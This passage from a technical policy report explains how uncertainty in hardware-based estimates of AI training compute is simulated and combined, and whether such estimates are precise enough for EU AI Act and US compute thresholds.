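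Other errors reinforce each other. Skilled engineers speed up each training step and recover faster from failures, so a developer with a high step-level rate probably loses less time to them too. Suppose the step-level rate lies between 0.2 and 0.45, and the productive share of the time between 60 and 97 percent. The error factor for whole-run utilization would be 1.6 if the two were independent and 1.9 if they always rose and fell together.

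### Simulating what the formula can't handle

Some unknowns have only a few possible answers. For example, a developer may have used its old cluster or its new one, or trained on A100s or H100s. Using a value midway between the options makes little sense here, because the estimator knows that value is wrong.

Monte Carlo simulation can combine the separate uncertainties into error bars. The estimator assigns each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results become the ends of the error bar. *Treatment of Uncertainties for National Estimates of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, from the British environment ministry Defra, describes the ability to include correlations between inputs as a major advantage over simple error formulas.

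Suppose a developer trained a model in BF16 on H100s, on either a 20,000-chip cluster or a 100,000-chip one, and the evidence favors neither. Training took between 60 and 140 days. Utilization has an error factor of 1.73 around a central value of 0.35 for the smaller cluster and 0.30 for the larger one, which builds in the loss of efficiency. Three rounds of the simulation might go like this:

| Round | Cluster | Days | Utilization | Compute (FLOP) |
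|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 95 | 0.31 | 5.0e25 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 72 | 0.41 | 2.5e26 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 118 | 0.22 | 4.4e25 |

Over many rounds, the results form two humps, one around 5.5e25 FLOP and the other around 2.3e26. The middle 90 percent of results runs from 3.2e25 to 4.0e26. The median, 1.1e26, lies in the dip between the humps, and only about a tenth of the results are within a factor of 1.25 of it. A single log-normal curve with the same 90 percent range would put more than a fifth of the results there.

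The combination rule understates the error here. Treating 20,000 to 100,000 as an ordinary 90 percent range gives an error factor of 2.9, whereas the simulated range corresponds to 3.6. The rule assumes that values near the ends are rare, but in this case the true value is either 20,000 or 100,000.

Finding out which cluster the developer used would remove most of the uncertainty. If it was the smaller one, the range would shrink to between 2.7e25 and 1.1e26, an error factor of 2.0. Learning the exact utilization without identifying the cluster would leave the factor at 2.9. Until someone identifies the cluster, two estimates, each with its own error bar, are easier to interpret than one wide range around an improbable median.

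Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly separates its largest unknowns. It uses three scenarios for how much companies will invest, how many notable models they will release and how many of those will be near the largest in size. Within each scenario, it simulates the remaining inputs, such as the length of training runs, and gives 80 percent intervals. The scenarios predict about 10, 30 and 80 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to invent a probability for an investment boom, but readers who want one overall error bar have to decide how likely each scenario is.

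Ten thousand rounds are plenty for a problem like the two clusters, because the ends of the 90 percent range would shift by only about 1 percent from one simulation to the next. The input ranges are much less certain than that, and running more rounds doesn't improve them.

### How published studies report their ranges

Epoch AI's 2023 cost study drew 10,000 samples from four inputs. It allowed a factor of 2 either way for the chip's price, the training compute and the time before a company replaces its hardware, and used the 10 to 60 percent range for utilization. The resulting 90 percent interval ran from 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate. The combination rule gives an error factor of about 4.5 for the same inputs, so it would have produced nearly the same interval without sampling.

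The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues also used simulation, with normal distributions for utilization and depreciation and log-normal distributions for every other input. For models trained on GPUs, the 90 percent interval for the cost of hardware and energy ran from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, an error factor of about 3.7. Combining the error factors of just two inputs, 3 for chip-hours and 2 for the GPU's price, also gives 3.7, so the other inputs made almost no difference to the interval.

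Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with independent cost figures for only two models. For OPT-175B, they estimated $700,000 from hardware and energy, while the developers' logbook implies $1.98 million. The logbook figure is 2.8 times the estimate, which is within the 90 percent interval, though the logbook's hourly rate may cover more than hardware and energy. For BLOOM, the figures differed by a factor of about 1.5. Two models are too few to show whether the interval contains the true cost 90 percent of the time, but neither result suggests that it is too narrow.

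Epoch AI uses the same method for its data on the AI chip supply. According to its *FAQ*, the 90 percent intervals come from 10,000 simulation rounds, and staff compare them with estimates from banks and industry analysts. The width of an input's range usually affects the result more than the shape of its distribution. For example, a later version of the chip sales data switched the price uncertainty for AMD chips and Google's TPUs from uniform and normal distributions to log-normal ones, and the *Changelog* describes the effect on the medians and intervals as minor.

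Published ranges still need care, because they carry different probabilities and describe different things:

| Estimated quantity | Source | Range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of one training run | Epoch AI | 0.2 to 5 times the estimate | 90% |
| Hardware and energy cost of one run on GPUs | Cottier and colleagues | 0.3 to 4 times the estimate | 90% |
| Number of chips used for GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | 40,000 to 100,000 | 80% |
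| Yearly growth in the compute of leading models | Epoch AI | 3.74-fold to 4.62-fold | 80% |

The range for growth is by far the narrowest, even though the compute figures behind it are no more accurate than usual. Random errors partly average out over many models, but an error that all the estimates share does not.

### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

Suppose someone estimates the compute of 100 models, each with an independent error factor of 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the average shrinks by a factor of 10, so the group's typical compute is known to within a factor of 1.08. Now suppose all 100 estimates use a default utilization of 0.35, but the models actually averaged 0.24. The estimates are then about 1.5 times too high on average, and adding more models doesn't reduce that error.

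A simulation can account for errors shared across models by splitting the utilization error in two. Each round draws one shared error that applies to every model, then a separate error for each model. For example, an error factor of 1.73 could consist of a shared factor of 1.4 and an individual factor of 1.54. The split makes no difference for a single model, but in the average of 100 models the individual errors almost cancel out and the shared factor of 1.4 remains. Drawing utilization independently for every model would leave out the shared error and make the average look far too certain.

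*Hugging Carbon* in effect treats its errors as shared when it adds up emissions. It averages the typical errors of its groups of models, weighted by each group's share of the total, and gets about ±40 percent for all 5,227 models together. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel across thousands of models, and the total would be much more precise. The cautious treatment makes sense because many of the estimates depend on the same guesses about hardware and efficiency.

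Adding up central estimates also introduces a bias, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail that puts its mean above its median. For an error factor of 2.2 the mean is only 12 percent higher, but for a factor of 8.5 it is 2.3 times the median. Adding the central estimates for many secretive developers will therefore probably understate their total compute. The true correction is likely smaller than 2.3, since chip supplies limit the size of the largest runs.

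#### Does a shared error distort growth rates?

An error that changes every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, because it moves every estimate by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. For this reason, Epoch AI, which assumed 35 percent utilization for every model in its 2023 cost study, was more confident about the growth in costs than about their level.

An error that drifts over time changes the slope of the growth trend. If utilization rises 1.1-fold a year while estimators keep the same default, then after five years the newest estimates are too low by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.6, relative to the oldest. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 3,100-fold in five years. With the fixed default, estimated growth would be about 1,900-fold, or 4.5-fold a year.

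If an error shared by every model drifts over time, the effect is hard to see on a chart that spans several orders of magnitude. It matters more when someone quotes the growth rate with an error bar. Epoch AI got its range of 3.74 to 4.62 by bootstrapping, which means it refitted the trend 500 times, each time on a random resample of its models. This measures how much the trend depends on which models happen to be in the data, but it can't detect an error that every model shares. If such an error drifted by 10 percent a year, the growth rate would shift by about half the width of that range.

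In practice the effect on Epoch AI's figure should be smaller, because its staff count operations whenever they can, and those estimates don't depend on utilization. But developers of the largest models have become more secretive, and a trend that uses operation counts for the early years and hardware-based estimates for the later ones can show a false change in slope where the method changes.

The drift could also go the other way. If more developers adopted mixture-of-experts models and got utilization rates as low as those of Beam and Trinity Large, a fixed default would overstate the training compute of the newest models and exaggerate growth. But DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, had a much higher rate, which is a reason to doubt that the architecture alone would lower utilization that much.

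Comparing the levels of two series is riskier than comparing their slopes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates the cluster performance that each of the largest training runs needed, assuming 40 percent utilization for all of them, and plots the estimates beside the most powerful existing clusters. If real utilization was 20 percent, the runs needed clusters twice as powerful as the chart shows, and the apparent spare capacity is too large by the same factor.

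The choice of number format can cause an error of the same size. One version of the comparison rates each cluster at its highest speed in any format down to 8 bits, which for H100s is the FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3 achieved only 17 to 20 percent of the FP8 peak on its H800s, so by this measure a similar run needs a cluster about twice as powerful as the 40 percent assumption implies.

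## Are such estimates precise enough for legal compute thresholds?

Errors in compute estimates matter most when a law draws a line at a particular number of operations, because a developer just above the line has duties that a developer just below it doesn't. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models use three such lines:

| Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|
| More than 1e23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The European Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, so its provider has to document it and publish a summary of its training data |
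| More than a third of the original model's compute, spent on modifying that model | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties for the changes |
| More than 1e25 FLOP | The AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft |

Only the 1e25 threshold is in the Act itself. The other two come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under an annex to the guidelines, providers may measure training compute by counting operations or by using the hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U. If the number of chips changes during training, they apply the formula to each period and add up the results. An operation counts the same in every number format. The estimate must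 be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and the Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

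The thresholds appear not to have changed in the first half of 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 1e23 FLOP as the criterion for a general-purpose model, and its summary of that month's amendments to the Act mentions no change to the compute rules. It dates the guidelines to 2026, which conflicts with the date on the Commission's page.

Governments have mostly argued about the 1e25 figure. France and Germany pushed to raise it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), and the Commission can do so by itself through a delegated act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected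 tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### How strict is a 30 percent margin?

The margin is a percentage of the reported figure. If a provider reports 1e25 FLOP, the true value can be from 7e24 to 1.3e25. An estimate can therefore be up to 43 percent above the true value or 23 percent below it. To stay within those limits 90 percent of the time, an estimator needs an error factor of about 1.35.

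Suppose an estimator knows the chips, training time and number format exactly, and guesses 40 percent utilization. The estimate meets the margin only if the true utilization was between 28 and 52 percent. Llama 3.1 405B falls within this range at 35 to 37 percent, but Llama 3.1 70B falls below it at about 25 percent, and Beam and Trinity Large are much further outside it.

No single default rate can satisfy the margin for all four of those models. Their whole-run rates differ by a factor of more than three, but for any default, the highest true rate that the margin allows is only 1.86 times the lowest.

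An outsider usually has to estimate the chip count and training time as well as utilization. With the error factor of 2.2 calculated earlier for a fairly well-reported run, an estimate has about a 48 percent chance of being within 30 percent of the true value. If only utilization is unknown, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.6, the chance rises to 64 percent.

A developer can calculate its training compute without guessing, because it knows how many parameters its model has and how many tokens it processed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula and the detailed count differ by about 7 percent, which is less than a quarter of the margin. The developer can also do this calculation before training starts and learn early whether it will have to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues argue that every major developer keeps careful accounts of its compute anyway because compute is expensive.

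Even a developer with complete logs can report the wrong total if its software miscounts operations. In NVIDIA's own fleet, the training program overstated one job's operations threefold. A developer who copied that total into a notification would be far outside the allowed margin of error, without intending to mislead.

The formula in the guidelines also leaves room for mistakes. The guidelines define H as the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying which number format's peak to use. They define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which a provider could take to mean the figure of that name in NVIDIA's monitoring tools. Either mistake could double the estimate.

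### What has to be counted?

Disagreements about what to count can change the total by more than any measurement error. For the 1e25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

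Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and safety testing that don't improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the training of a larger model from which the new one learned by distillation, that is, by imitating its outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputation to save memory

For merged models, the choice of definition can change the total tenfold. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture of experts assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest single model's compute, 1e25 FLOP, partly because this is practical. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights, 1e26 FLOP.

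Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem for Beam. Its pretraining used 3.3e24 FLOP, well under the 1e25 threshold, but the chips used for reinforcement learning could have added 5.7e25 FLOP at their BF16 peak. The Commission's general rule would presumably cover most of that work, including the attempts the model generated for practice. Beam therefore crossed the threshold if those chips averaged more than about 12 percent utilization, and nobody outside Reflection can tell whether they did.

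### The Commission's own examples

The Commission set the threshold for general-purpose models at 1e23 FLOP after estimating the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each. It counted operations for six and got between 7.5e22 and 3.7e23 FLOP. For the other two, it used the hardware formula and assumed 50 percent utilization without giving a reason.

Model B generates images, and its developer reported 200,000 hours on A100s:

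- 200,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2e8 chip-seconds
- 7.2e8 chip-seconds × 300e12 FLOP/s = 2.16e23 FLOP at peak speed
- 2.16e23 × 0.5 = 1.08e23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 1e23. Model B would fall below the threshold it helps to justify if its utilization were under 46 percent, and a default of 30 percent gives an estimate of 6.5e22.

Model H is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. At 50 percent utilization, that gives 6.5e23 FLOP, the highest of the eight. The estimate looks doubtful beside the others, because a model of that size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The most the Commission counted for any model was 36 trillion, and if Model H had processed that many, its utilization would have been 16 percent. The GPU-hours may also include work other than ordinary training of the model itself. Either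 way, 50 percent is a poor guess at utilization over a small model's total GPU-hours.

None of this undermines the 1e23 line, since the six operation counts would support it alone. The danger is that a provider or an analyst will copy the 50 percent. Llama 3.1 70B shows what could happen. Meta reported 7.0 million GPU-hours, and an operation count gives 6.3e24 FLOP:

| Assumed utilization | Estimate for Llama 3.1 70B | Above 1e25? |
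|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5e24 FLOP | No |
| 0.4 | 9.97e24 FLOP | No, by 0.3 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.25e25 FLOP | Yes |

For the same chips and hours, the estimate can fall above or below the threshold depending on which reasonable default utilization the estimator picks. Synthetic data and other additions could raise the true total somewhat above 6.3e24 FLOP, but they don't cause the difference between the rows.

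Something similar happens at the lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP. EngGPT2's developers estimated 5.7e22 FLOP using their measured utilization. With the Commission's 50 percent, the estimate would have been 1.4e23, and a small developer might have concluded that it had the duties that come with a general-purpose model, even though its own measurements put it below the threshold.

### Turning an error bar into a probability

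An estimate with an error bar rarely gives a yes or no at a threshold, but it does give a probability. If T is the threshold, E the central estimate and k the error factor, and the error is log-normal, the chance that the true value exceeds T is:

P = Φ(1.645 × ln(E ÷ T) ÷ ln k)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For an estimate of 8e24 FLOP with an error factor of 2.2:

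- ln(0.8) = −0.223
- 1.645 × (−0.223) ÷ ln 2.2 = −0.47
- Φ(−0.47) = 0.32

The model's training compute has about a 32 percent chance of being above 1e25, even though the estimate is below it. The next table gives the chance for other estimates. The first probability column uses an error factor of 1.35, which corresponds to the Commission's margin, and the last uses the factor of 8.5 calculated earlier for a secretive developer.

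| Central estimate | k = 1.35 | k = 2.2 | k = 3 | k = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e24 FLOP | under 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 5e24 FLOP | under 0.1% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 8e24 FLOP | 11% | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| 2e25 FLOP | over 99.9% | 93% | 85% | 70% |

These figures assume that the estimator knew nothing else about the model. Small models are much more common than large ones, so the real chance for a model picked from a long list is probably a little lower.

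To be 95 percent sure that a model is below the threshold T, its estimate must be below T ÷ k, where k is the error factor; to be 95 percent sure that it is above, the estimate must be above T × k. With an error factor of 2.2, estimates between 4.5e24 and 2.2e25 FLOP are therefore inconclusive. With 8.5, the inconclusive range is 1.2e24 to 8.5e25 FLOP, which includes GPT-4 and most of the other models discussed so far.

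A company that trains the largest models passes through the narrower zone quickly, because the zone covers a factor of 4.8, about one year's growth in the compute of leading models. The hard cases are developers slightly behind the leaders, and there may be many of them. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 1e25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

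American rules have mostly used a higher threshold, 1e26. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report models above it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number to define a frontier model.

It is uncertain whether GPT-4.5's training compute exceeded 1e26 FLOP. The hardware-based estimate, 2.3e26 FLOP with an error factor of 2.4, implies a 94 percent chance that it did. The estimate from benchmark scores, 6.4e25 FLOP with an error factor of about 5, implies a 32 percent chance. Both estimates imply at least a 97 percent chance that it exceeded the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

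A company that modifies someone else's model knows its own compute but has to compare it with the original developer's, which it must estimate as an outsider. If its best estimate for the original is 3e24 FLOP with an error factor of 3, the one-third threshold is 1e24 FLOP but could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3e23 to 3e24. This is the only place in the EU rules where an outsider's guess at utilization could directly decide a company's legal duties.

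In other cases the provider makes the estimate, and an outsider's figure can at most prompt a question. A 32 percent chance seems a fair reason to ask a company for its records, but not to fine it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that providers must supply on request includes computational resources and energy consumption, so the AI Office can replace an outside estimate with the developer's numbers. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities fall short of that level. These options make a modest error near the threshold less serious than it would be under a strict cutoff.

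### Can regulators avoid the default altogether?

One method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, leaves out utilization and multiplies chip-days by peak speed. This gives an upper bound because no chip can exceed its peak. If the bound is below the threshold, so is the model's training compute, whatever the utilization was. For H100s in BF16, the bound reaches 1e25 FLOP at about 2.8 million GPU-hours.

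The method works as a screen but not as an estimate. All the runs in this table were below 1e25 FLOP by operation count, except that Beam's figures cover pretraining only:

| Run | At BF16 peak (FLOP) | Operation count (FLOP) | Does the bound clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2e24 | 7.2e23 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.5e24 | 3.3e24 | Only at the BF16 peak |
| Trinity Large | 1.3e25 | 1.3e24 | No |
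| Apertus 70B | 2.1e25 | 6.7e24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5e25 | 6.3e24 | No |
| Beam | 2.6e25 | 3.3e24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 did most of its arithmetic in FP8, so a true upper bound on its training compute has to use the FP8 peak. That bound is 1.9e25 FLOP, which no longer shows that the model fell below the 1e25 threshold. Four-bit training makes such bounds even less useful for ruling models out. At the GB300's FP4 peak, 256 GPUs would in theory reach 1e25 FLOP in 30 days. The bound also depends on a complete chip count, so it can wrongly place a run below the threshold if the run used an unknown second site.

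A second option is to have developers file both a hardware-based estimate and an operation count. Erben and colleagues favor the hardware method for regulation because chip-hours are less sensitive information than a model's design, and a cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm them. They recommend checking one method against the other and calculating in more detail when the two differ significantly.

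If the operation count and the hardware-based estimate disagree and a regulator needs one number, their geometric mean is a reasonable compromise only when both are about equally good. The mean differs from each by the same factor, which would be about 1.3 for the largest gap in Epoch AI's 2022 comparison, a factor of 1.7. That is about the size of the Commission's margin. For Llama 3.1 70B, the operation count is 6.3e24 and the hardware-based estimate with a 50 percent default utilization is 1.25e25. Their geometric mean is 8.9e24, a much worse estimate than the operation count alone.

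Filing both a hardware-based estimate and an operation count helps find mistakes. A large gap between them might mean that the operation count left out a stage, such as reinforcement learning, or that software miscounted an unusual layer. This comparison doesn't work if the developer calculated utilization from the same operation count.

The third option is to measure utilization with the counters on the chips, as NVIDIA's engineers did across their fleet. The measurement replaces the default and doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so a cloud provider could supply it without learning how its customer's model works. Records for each chip would be unwieldy, since hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, average utilization and total running time.

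Counter readings still need correcting to fit the Commission's definition. They include recomputation, which providers may leave out. With full recomputation, the true figure is 75 percent of the reading, which is just inside the 30 percent margin and leaves almost no room for other errors. Evaluations and abandoned experiments on the same cluster must also be subtracted, which requires readings for each job. For a run in mixed formats, the calculation must use the effective peak speed instead of the one on the data sheet.

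A developer that already logs its jobs can make these corrections in an afternoon, but an outside analyst can't read the counters and has to assume a utilization rate until the developer or its cloud provider publishes one.
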